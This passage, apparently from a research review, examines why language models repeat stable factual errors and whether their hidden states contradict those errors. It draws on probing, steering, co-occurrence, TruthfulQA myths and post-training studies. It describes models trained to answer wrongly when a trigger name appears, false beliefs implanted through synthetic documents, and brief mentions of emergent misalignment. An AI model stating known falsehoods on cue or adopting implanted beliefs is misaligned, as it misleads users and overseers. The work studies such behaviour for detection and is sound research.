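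They also concede that their probes may detect what people widely believe as well as what is true. If so, a probe could classify a popular misconception as true for the same reason the model repeats it.

### True, false or unknown

Most probes place statements on a single line that runs from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that a model may have no information about whether a statement is true or false. To test this, they wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They labelled these invented statements "neither".

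In tests on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, common probes trained on true and false statements often confidently labelled invented cases as true or false, even when the probes could abstain. The probes also performed worse on datasets they weren't trained on.

Their alternative trains separate probes for true, false and neither, and turns their scores into probabilities with a softmax. It uses every token in the sentence, whereas most probes use only the last. This method transferred better than the others. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which they would have to be if a single line captured both.

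Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then added the "true" direction to a model's hidden states as it was about to complete a sentence. This shifted the probability of the correct words more than the probability of randomly chosen ones, and the effect was nearly three times as large as with a standard probe's direction (0.44 against 0.16 on a standardised scale). The result also partly answers the general objection to probes, by showing that at least some of the information a probe finds can affect what the model writes.

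A low score could mean that the hidden states mark an answer as false or that they contain little about it. In the Volvo example, BMW and the correct answer, "Volvo", both scored close to zero, and a probe with a single line can't show which explanation applies to BMW. A three-way probe could, because it labels answers as true, false or unknown. If it labelled the model's answer false and the alternative true, that would show the contradiction much more clearly than a difference in rank.

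The invented statements also have a weakness, since a probe may detect that "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string without detecting a lack of knowledge. Real but obscure towns would be a harder test. The researchers also point out that people supply the training labels, which may not match what a model has stored. If a model has learned a falsehood from its training text, its hidden states may mark that falsehood as true, and a probe trained on enough such cases would learn to correct for the model's errors instead of revealing them.

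### Disagreement as uncertainty

Even when a probe is right and the output is wrong, the two may not disagree strongly. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the confidence of each in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-no questions from BoolQ, science questions from SciQ with two options each, and true or false claims from CREAK. They describe three ways in which a probe can outperform the output:

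- Confabulation: the model's output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- Heterogeneity: the probe and the output do well on different questions.
- "Deception": the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong.

They kept the word "deception" from earlier papers and don't mean that the model intends to mislead anyone. Most of the disagreements they found were of the other types. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse.

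Only CREAK produced many confident disagreements. GPT-J's outputs were right on 50.4% of CREAK's claims, about the same as guessing, while the probe was right on 71.0%. But the probe also made many errors there, and the researchers suspect that a better prompt would have changed the outputs a lot. A badly placed threshold may be part of the cause, as it was for Villuri and colleagues' logical arguments.

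Part of the probe's advantage also came from having training examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on the same kind of questions, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, although the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. For GPT-J on SciQ, averaging the probe's probabilities with the original model's outputs raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%, so each contained some information the other lacked.

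These models are far behind current ones, and the researchers didn't repeat any questions to find stable errors, but their distinction is still useful. In the Volvo example, the output is fairly confident in BMW, but the probe scores every answer below 0.5. That fits their description of confabulation better than it fits confident disagreement. For the Welsh town, Orgad and colleagues report that Blaenavon had the highest score but not how high it was, so that case could be either type.

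### The same fact in other words

If a model's hidden states really favour the right answer, they should still favour it when someone rephrases the question. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much hidden states change in 16 models. They varied the wording, format, context and language of 4,411 factual questions and mathematics problems, producing 76,766 versions in all.

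They recorded the hidden state just before each answer and removed the shifts that all questions had in common, such as those that come from switching to another language. They then divided the remaining distance from the original question's state by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. If d is the result, averaged over the later layers, the stability score is

S = 1/(1 + d)

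A score of 1 means the state didn't move, and 0.5 means it moved as far as the usual distance between two separate facts. On factual questions, average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, and nine of the 16 models scored below 0.5. A new version of a question can therefore change the hidden state more than switching to a different fact does.

Errors are more common when the hidden states move. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first answered correctly, it was right on 83.8% of further versions when the hidden states were stable and on 66.3% when they weren't. The researchers also inserted the hidden state from the original question while the model read a new version. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the inserted state came from a different fact of the same type. So these states contain information about the particular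 fact, and the model uses it.

Shi and colleagues didn't use a truth probe, and they studied facts that the models at first got right, so their results are only indirect evidence about contradicted errors. But if the support for an answer that a model gives can shift this much, the support for one it almost never gives is probably no steadier. A probe that ranks Blaenavon first for one wording of a question might not for another. Neither Orgad and colleagues nor Gekhman and colleagues report testing this, which would require only paraphrases of the same questions.

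### Models trained to err on cue

Researchers can test whether a probe follows the truth when the output doesn't by training a model to make known errors. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using eight base models and twelve sets of questions. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name Bob did. For example, when the prompt contains Bob, the model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, or picks a region's largest city as its capital.

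They trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the output nearly always coincide. Such a probe could have learned to read either one. The researchers then applied it to Bob's prompts, where the two come apart, and calculated how much of the difference between untruthful and truthful performance it recovered:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a floor, the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and a ceiling, the score of a probe trained to predict the truth on Alice's prompts. When the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the best method recovered about 75% of the gap, with an average AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

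Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, but probes in later layers sometimes followed Bob's answer instead. This suggests that the model works out the correct answer first and replaces it closer to the output.

These experiments show that a linear probe can read the truth while a model consistently states something else. A probe that detected only what the model was about to say would have failed. But the probes were more likely to succeed here than on ordinary errors, because each model had to give Alice correct answers and so probably kept computing them. No known part of Mistral-7B-Instruct's training required it to keep "Blaenavon" available while it answered "Caerleon".

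### Errors that the hidden states share

The evidence is more mixed for mistakes that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. A typical problem lists how quantities depend on each other, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and asks for one of them. The models wrote out their solutions step by step, so the researchers could find the first wrong step in each.

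Before each step, one kind of probe predicted whether the model already had what it needed to calculate a quantity, and another predicted whether the quantity was both ready to calculate and necessary for the answer. On problems longer than any in the training data, both kinds were right about 98% to 99% of the time overall.

The probes' accuracy fell sharply at the first wrong step. When the model tried to calculate a quantity too early, the probe for readiness correctly marked it not ready in only 57% to 77% of cases, depending on the problems. The probe for quantities both ready and necessary was right in 40% to 61% of cases. In the remaining cases, the hidden state contained the same mistake as the written solution. Ye and colleagues conclude that many of the model's mistakes are systematic, not the result of randomness in choosing words.

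Some mistakes showed up in the probes' output before the model began to write. When a correct solution included an unnecessary step, the probes had usually already marked the quantity computed in that step as necessary.

The probes in this study track steps in a calculation rather than compare a true answer with a false one, so their figures can't be assumed to hold for trivia. They do show that one small model can make two kinds of error. In some, the hidden state has the right information but the model writes the wrong step, and in others the information is already wrong. A probe that is nearly perfect on average can therefore be of little help in telling which kind a given error is.

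### Which stable errors are contradicted?

Caerleon counts as a contradicted error, but the evidence that the model encodes "Blaenavon" as the right answer is weaker, because the probe was tested on only two names and one wording of the question. The Volvo question gives better evidence that the model encodes the right answers, because the probe ranked them first among six. Their scores were low, though, so the disagreement is about the order of the answers and isn't a confident one.

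A stronger case that the probe reads truth would need it to score the right answer above both the repeated mistake and several plausible alternatives. If a question has only two possible answers, scoring the right one above the mistake is enough. The result should also hold under different wordings, and the probe should be trained on pairs of answers to other questions of the same kind, so that it can't rely on difficulty.

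No published set of stable errors has gone through all of these checks. It is reasonable to call an individual error contradicted if it passes the checks that apply to it, and to treat the rest as unclassified. Confident mistakes about famous people deserve the most suspicion, because the hidden states behind these mistakes closely resemble those behind correct answers.

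## Can associations learned from the training text explain the mistake?

A model may repeat a mistake because the wrong answer appears more often than the right one in its training text, or more often near the words of the question. This could make the model more likely to give the wrong answer even if it has also learned the right one. For example, "Caerleon" may be more strongly associated than "Blaenavon" with words such as "town" and "southeast Wales".

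### A toy model

Suppose a model's score for an answer a is the sum of two parts:

u(a) = A(a) + E(a)

A is association, or how well the answer goes with the words of the question in general. E is evidence, or what the model has learned about the specific fact. At temperature 1, the odds of Caerleon against Blaenavon are exp(u(Caerleon) − u(Blaenavon)), so a split of 29 to 1 needs a gap of ln 29, or about 3.4 nats. These invented numbers produce it:

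| Answer | Association | Evidence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caerleon | 6.4 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Blaenavon | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The association favours Caerleon by 5.4 and the evidence favours Blaenavon by 2.0, so Caerleon leads by 3.4. A probe that reads only the evidence would rank Blaenavon first. Without the association, the model would answer Blaenavon about 88% of the time.

This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities for the Welsh question, and a real model may not add them up like this. But there is some support for treating them as different. Zhang, Li and Wu report in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models represent the two kinds of knowledge differently, and that models trained on a few texts about a new fact tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact itself.

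The toy model also shows that association could fully explain a repeated mistake without establishing that the model's internal states contradict it. If the evidence were equal for both towns and association favoured Caerleon by 3.4, the answers would still split 29 to 1, but nothing inside the model would favour the truth.

If associations learned from the training text cause stable errors, wrong answers should tend to be names that are common in that text, and removing the misleading cue should make the errors rarer. Whether the model then gives the right answer depends on the evidence.

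### Are the wrong answers more familiar?

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested models whose training text is public. GPT-J and three smaller models learned from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. Kang and Choi counted how many documents in it mention both the subject of a fact and each possible answer. They then had the models complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". Some of GPT-J's mistakes fit the hypothesis well (the numbers are document counts):

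| Fact | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birthplace of Tim Mitchell | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Place where Yutaka Abe died | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Owner of Bell Labs | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

In 38% of all GPT-J's errors, the model's answer appeared with the subject in the training text more often than the right answer did. The share was 95% for facts whose right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any common word would appear with the subject more often than such an answer. Kang and Choi don't report how often a randomly chosen wrong answer would appear with the subject more often than the right one.

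In the other 62% of errors, the model's answer appeared with the subject no more often than the right answer did, so these counts can't explain the mistake. Associations with the rest of the sentence still might, such as a link between "was born in" and "London", which the counts don't include.

Relying on association usually gives the right answer. When Kang and Choi limited the candidates to answers of the right kind, choosing the one that appeared most often with the subject was right about 60% of the time, as good as GPT-J. Training a model to predict text therefore encourages it to learn such associations, including those that lead to mistakes.

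Kang and Choi also tried to weaken the bias by training the models further on facts whose answers rarely appear with their subjects. The models memorised more of the rare facts in that training set but did no better on other rare facts. If the models had already stored those other facts and association merely outweighed them, this training might have helped the models recall some of them. The lack of improvement is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the training may not have reduced the bias much.

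### False answers from true statements

Counts alone can't show that familiarity causes the errors. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled familiarity by training models from scratch on artificial text that contained only true statements. They use "overshadowing" to mean that a common piece of knowledge suppresses a rarer one. In their example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un because "North Korea" overshadows "singer".

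Their training text contained pairs of prompts that shared most of their words but had different answers. The common prompt appeared in m statements and the rare one in n. After training, the researchers measured how often the model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, and divided this by how often it gave the common answer to the common prompt, where it was correct. The result, R, rose with the logarithm of the imbalance P = m/n:

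R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

Here α and P_c are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the imbalance therefore adds the same amount to R, whether from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. R rose in the same way with model size and with the length of the prompt relative to its distinctive part. If the distinctive part is the single token "singer" in a seven-token prompt, the relative length is 7.

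The formulas also predicted the error rates of existing models that the researchers trained further on invented facts, with an average relative error of 8%. An earlier study, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), likewise found more errors with greater imbalance and in larger models. However, *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall improves with model size and with how often a topic appears. A larger model can recall more facts overall and still be more likely to confuse a rare fact with a common one that resembles it.

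These experiments are the best evidence that an imbalance in the training text can cause false answers, even when every sentence in the text is true. But the experiments don't show that the model still has the rare fact when it makes the mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the distinctive words lose their separate representation and merge into the shared ones. If so, the evidence for the right answer would be missing rather than outweighed.

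### The right answer in second place

If association outweighs a fact the model has stored, the right answer should often be almost as probable as the wrong one. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such cases in output probabilities. In its example, a model gives Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also assigns a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. For LLaMA3-8B on questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, a token matching the right answer was the most probable one 17.2% of the time and among the five most probable 57.9% of the time.

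The jump probably overstates what the model knows. A token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "Houston" would match "Boston". The 57.9% is also higher than every figure in the paper's breakdown by subject popularity for k = 5, which gives 48.3% for the most popular subjects, 42.4% for the middle group and 36.9% for the most obscure.

Many of these cases weren't false answers either. The prompt allowed the model to say "unsure", and more than half of its responses were uninformative. When Tao and colleagues blocked such responses and had the model continue from its next most probable token, its accuracy on the most popular subjects rose only from 9.8% to 13.6%.

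Even with stricter matching, a high rank would be weak evidence of knowledge. Olympia is a city in Washington, so association alone could put it in the top five, along with Tacoma and Spokane. A model that ranks Olympia second still ranks Seattle above it, whereas the probe in the Volvo case put the right answers first.

### Subtracting the association

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the effect of association while the model answers. Their method, CoDA, hides words in the prompt one at a time to find one that the model is neglecting. It then compares the probability of each possible next token y with and without that word:

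score(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the word hidden)

For example, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. If hiding "African" barely changes Bengio's probability, the subtraction cancels his lead and favours names whose probability depends on that word. In the toy model, the second term estimates the association.

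CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 41.4% to 65.0% on one set of overshadowed facts and from 20.8% to 46.8% on another. Choosing the most consistent of several sampled answers lowered accuracy on both sets, to 40.2% and 16.4%, as expected if the model repeats its mistakes. CoDA also helped on tasks such as ending a familiar proverb with an unusual word. The prompt supplies the right answer in those tasks, so the gains show that the model followed its instructions more closely, not that it recalled a stored fact.

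Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, compared layers instead of prompts. They also used the capital of Washington as an example. When they applied the readout to successive layers, "Seattle" had a similar probability throughout, while "Olympia" became more probable in the later layers. They suggest that early layers favour words that merely sound plausible and later layers add facts. DoLa therefore picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from those of the last layer and subtracts them:

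score(x) = log q_last(x) − log q_early(x)

In four LLaMA models, this raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA by 12 to 17 points. It had much less effect on how often the models chose the single best answer from a list. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 25.6% to 32.2%, but the three larger ones changed by at most a little over one point.

DoLa also can't correct errors in which the model strongly prefers the wrong token. To avoid choosing implausible words, it considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. If each Welsh town were a single token, Blaenavon would have about a twenty-ninth of Caerleon's probability, so DoLa would exclude it whatever the earlier layers contained. CoDA's cut-off is a hundredth, so it would still consider Blaenavon.

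Later tests of DoLa were less encouraging. *PruneCD* (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the contrast between layers is too weak to correct wrong greedy answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried DoLa on 324 errors by Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. It removed only 27 (8.3%). In the instruction-tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested, 68% of errors of this kind came back with the same wrong answer in repeated sampling.

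Huang and colleagues also examined such errors layer by layer in Mistral-7B. For roughly the first 85% of the layers, no token had a clear lead. The wrong token then gained a large lead within about three layers. The first token of the right answer ranked below 50th in more than a third of the errors, and probes on the middle layers didn't find it either.

This is hard to reconcile with the toy model, at least for these errors. The models showed little sign of a lasting early preference for the wrong answer, or of a right answer that could replace it. However, confident errors were most common for less well-known subjects, so the models may never have learned many of these facts. The tests also looked for the right answer among the words the model might write next, whereas Orgad and colleagues' probe compared answers the model had already written.

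### Why did a model say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8?

Some language models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Associations learned from the training text could explain this mistake, because 9.11 comes after 9.8 in dates, Bible verses and software versions. In 2024, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, linked the mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct partly to neurons that respond to dates and Bible verses, and reported that switching such neurons off could correct the answer.

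*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) gives a different account of the same mistake in the same model. The model was wrong in all 1,000 runs with a prompt laid out as "Q:" and "A:", and right in all 1,000 with a plainer layout, though the repetitions add little because the decoding was greedy. Sandoval then replaced the output of the layer 10 attention mechanism during the "Q:" prompt with its output from the plain prompt. This corrected the answer every time, and the reverse swap caused the mistake every time.

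The layout of the prompt can therefore decide the answer even when the numbers stay the same. This fits the broad idea of a misleading cue, but the cue is the format, not a link between 9.11 and dates. The repair used activations from a run that got the answer right, so it doesn't show that the model represented the right answer while making the mistake. It also may not generalise, because only two of five pairs of numbers produced the error with the "Q:" layout, and the repair failed on the second, 10.9 and 10.11.

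Switching off a component that contributes to a mistake does not always correct it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in mathematics, where a model writes a plus for a minus or the reverse. The researchers tested attention heads, the parallel parts of attention in each layer, by switching them off one at a time, and this corrected no answers. The strongest head had less than 7% of the combined effect of the feed-forward networks, the layers' other main components.

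### Testing association on contradicted errors

None of these studies began with errors that a probe contradicts. Kang and Choi's counts would apply directly to such errors in a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo, in which Zhang and colleagues found that common knowledge tends to overshadow rarer knowledge. Researchers could count how often the repeated answer and the right one appear near the words of each question, then remove the suspected cue. If the language model then gave the right answer, that would support the toy model. It might instead give a different wrong name, as may often happen with associated hallucinations. Association would then explain the original mistake but not why the probe favors the right answer.

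## Is the model repeating what many people wrongly believe?

Associations can lead to false answers even when every sentence in the training text is true, but real training text also contains false statements, some of them very common. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the model's training text makes it likely, so that learning to predict the text encourages it. They asked GPT-3 models of four sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest replied only that you smash a mirror, and the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. GPT-3 also answered that 1241 times 123 is 14812 (it is 152,643), but that is an ordinary failure to learn, because the training text doesn't favour that number.

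A simple calculation shows why imitation can produce stable errors. Suppose a fraction q of the texts that answer a question give the myth and the rest give the truth. If a model gives the myth with probability p, its average training loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Training loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match those of its training text. If nine training texts in ten repeat a myth, a perfectly trained model repeats it in about nine samples out of ten at temperature 1, and every time with greedy decoding.

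### The original finding and what became of it

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely. They discarded some that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, then added 380 more without testing them first. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a human participant answered 94% truthfully. Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

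Discarding questions that GPT-3 got right could have exaggerated its errors, but the GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend even though no questions were discarded based on their answers. Lin and colleagues also turned the questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each, and larger models did better on these. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Together, these checks suggest that the myths, rather than the form of the questions, caused most of the errors.

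Those models are now old. Lin and colleagues released a version with two options per question in 2025, and recent models come close to the human score on it, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026). But a high score on this version is weak evidence of truthfulness. Namjoo and colleagues built a classifier that uses only six superficial features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negative words. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 68.9% accuracy without access to the questions. Accuracy fell to 62.5% when they left out the count of negative words, which is a useful cue because the right response to a myth is often a denial.

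Some of the remaining errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reviewed Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct's answers and found that more than 200 of those marked wrong by a common scoring method could be right. For example, when asked what "WIKI" stands for, Llama models answer that the word comes from Hawaiian, but the reference answer is that it doesn't stand for anything. Bang and colleagues also consider the benchmark saturated, because models have seen it in training.

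### Three states behind the same answer

Suppose a model says in every sample that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Its hidden states might represent the myth in one of three ways:

- as true, so that the internals share the error;
- as something people widely believe, with no information about whether it is true;
- as false, while something else makes it the most likely answer.

Only a model that represents the myth as false is making a contradicted error.

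Bao and colleagues conceded that a probe trained on simple facts may detect common belief as well as truth, because the two usually go together. To tell them apart, researchers need false statements that many people believe, or true statements that few people believe.

### Probing and steering on misconceptions

TruthfulQA contains many such statements, and Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes on it. Each probe used the output of a single attention head in LLaMA-7B, an early open model, after the model had processed a question and an answer. The best probe classified 83.3% of the answers correctly, compared with about 56% for labelling every answer false. Li and colleagues report that the probe's accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy when it wrote its own answers.

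That gap doesn't mean the model contradicts itself on 40% of the questions, because judging a finished answer is easier than producing one. The probe may also have used some of the superficial cues that Namjoo and colleagues found.

Li and colleagues then tested whether steering the most informative heads could change the model's answers. They shifted each head's output h along θ, the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones:

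h → h + ασθ

σ is the standard deviation of activations along θ, and α sets the strength of the intervention. The intervention raised the share of true answers from 32.7% to 66.6% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Evasive replies such as "I have no comment" count as true on this benchmark, but they can't explain the gain, because a combined score for truth and informativeness rose just as much. The direction also mattered, since in a separate comparison with LLaMA-7B, the learned direction raised truthfulness by 13.5 points and a random direction raised it by less than one point.

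Steering helped less when Alpaca had to rank a list of given answers by probability. The share of questions on which it ranked a true answer first rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. Part of the effect may therefore be a tendency to deny claims, which is usually right on TruthfulQA. Denial is less likely to explain LLaMA-7B's gains of 1.5 to 4.7 points on three other sets of questions. These results are moderate evidence that early models had usable information against some of the myths they repeated.

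### Copying falsehoods from the prompt

Imitation overrides a right answer most clearly when the prompt contains false examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a review is positive. In some prompts every label was wrong in a consistent way. They then applied each model's own readout to its earlier layers to see which label each layer would produce.

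In GPT-J, accuracy was similar after correct and false examples up to about layer 13, then diverged. Averaged over 14 datasets, the full model was right 65.5% of the time after correct examples and 37.4% after false ones. When Halawi and colleagues removed everything after layer 16, accuracy after false examples rose to 47.7%. They traced much of the drop in accuracy to a few attention heads in the later layers, which copy the labels of similar examples. Switching off five of these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples, while switching off five random heads had little effect.

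Since this method doesn't train a probe, a probe's quirks can't explain the result. But the size of the effect varies a lot between models. Removing the later layers improved GPT-J by about ten points, GPT2-XL by less than three, and GPT-NeoX by less than one.

It is also unclear whether the same thing happens with myths, because a model learns those in training, whereas here it could copy the falsehood from the prompt. Huang and colleagues found no sign that earlier layers favoured the right answer when a model made a confident factual error.

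### Playing a character

A model can also say false things because it is playing someone who believed them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. They compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. This separates whether a statement is true from whether someone believes it, which a test of popular myths would also need to do.

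The researchers scaled the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers written in character made it adopt the character's identity almost perfectly, but raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the model was made to assert one of these beliefs and then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it stood by the belief only 14% of the time. This suggests that the training mostly changed what the model said, with little effect on which statements its hidden states represented as true.

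Even so, the false beliefs scored 0.43 on average after this training. That was lower than the 0.86 average for true statements from the same era, but not low enough to mark the beliefs as clearly false. A popular myth might get a similar score, and then we couldn't tell whether the model represents it as false.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate beliefs the character would have endorsed from those the character would have rejected. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003), so a model can represent what someone would say separately from what is true. They did not test whether this also holds for what the public believes today.

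More intensive training had a larger effect. Training the model on a written account of the character's worldview, and then on self-descriptions in character, raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, misbehaves much more widely. This raised the scores of statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28.

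### Falsehoods learned from documents

Models learn myths from their training text, so the closest experiments add a falsehood to that text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents written as though a false claim were true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then applied a probe trained on ordinary facts.

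For most claims, the probe marked the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. The models also usually stuck to the claim when debating another model. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is behavioural evidence that the model's internal states disagreed with the mistake it repeated.

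A stricter probe gave a different result. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to pick out the false ones, testing each probe on a topic it had not been trained on. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event dated after the model's original training data ended. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents used to implant the facts contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

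Slocum and colleagues also found that a persuasive prompt could make the standard probe mark a falsehood as true, even though the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Such a probe may partly detect what the current text presents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues found little change from prompts that only described a character, but Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 prompts for each claim.

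Another way of reading hidden states supports the distinction between prompting and training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, translated the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect" as signs of disbelief. When the prompt stated a false fact and the model processed text that assumed it, these terms appeared far more often than without the false fact. A version trained on documents about that fact showed no such rise. The terms still appeared for other false facts, so the measurement still worked after training.

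These experiments suggest that when training text repeats a plausible myth and rarely contradicts it, the model's internal states will usually represent the myth as true. Real text is less one-sided than the synthetic documents, because people also write articles that debunk myths. A model may therefore be more likely to represent a famous superstition as false than an obscure misconception that few people have corrected, though none of these studies tested this.

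### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If a widespread human myth causes an error, models from different companies should make the same error, since they learn from much of the same text. The 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues measured between two models' stable errors seems to count against this. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found far more agreement. For multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, they counted how often the models chose the same wrong option. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. It was 42% across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, compared with 13% for random choices.

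The two measures answer different questions. Kim and colleagues leave out every question that either model answers correctly. Tan and colleagues start with one model's stable errors and ask how many of them the other model shares, so questions that the other model gets right lower the figure. Their overlap is roughly a product of three probabilities:

overlap = P(B is wrong) × P(B gives A's answer, if wrong) × P(B repeats it, if it gives A's answer)

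All three apply to questions on which model A makes a stable error. With invented values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the overlap is 9%, even though the models agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. Answer format also affects the overlap. Tan and colleagues' models wrote their own answers, which allows many more wrong answers than a short list of options does. The questions also came from general trivia and science, where there may be few popular myths for models to share.

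High agreement is also weak evidence of a myth, because models can share mistakes for other reasons. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company. This may be because strong models fail mainly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Models can also agree because they favor certain option positions, so Ding compared the agreement between GPT-4.1 and Claude models with the agreement expected from each model's own habits of choosing wrong options. At least one of these comparisons had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and its result was not statistically significant.

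*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions and attractive wrong options, but the agreement figures alone can't show which matters more.

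Models can share an error that doesn't come from a popular false belief. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models unanimously gave an answer marked wrong on six problems. Two of the answers were right but in an unexpected format. On one of the other four problems, all the models followed a common convention in chemistry and gave an energy of 1900 kJ per mole, while the reference answer gave the energy per gram.

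Imitation is therefore a good explanation for errors that match a known myth, but a poor one for the Caerleon answer, since there is no well-known belief that Caerleon became a World Heritage Site in 2000. If other models also kept answering Caerleon when asked the same question, the error would probably have a shared source in their training text, though that source could be an association with Welsh towns rather than a false statement that people repeat.

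## What part does post-training play?

Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model that kept answering Caerleon, was trained to follow instructions after pretraining on ordinary text. Most chatbots go through several stages of such post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers, often through direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, it produces answers and receives a reward for good ones.

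Post-training could contribute to a repeated mistake by raising the model's confidence in an answer that was already slightly more probable than the others, by changing how its hidden states become an answer, or by rewarding an answer other than the one its hidden states rank first. Researchers compare a post-trained model with its base model to distinguish these possibilities.

### From a mild preference to a repeated answer

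Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. Training that favours likely answers can have the effect of raising each probability to a power k and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

p′ᵢ = pᵢᵏ / Σⱼ pⱼᵏ

With k = 5, 0.6⁵ is about 0.078 and 0.4⁵ about 0.010, so the split becomes roughly 88 to 12. The model has learned nothing new about the question, but its mild preference for the wrong answer has become a stable error. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 would produce the same split, but here the model itself has changed, so the split appears at temperature 1.

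Reinforcement learning can cause such sharpening even if nobody rewards certainty directly. Developers often add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The best possible outcome of such training gives each answer a the probability

p′(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

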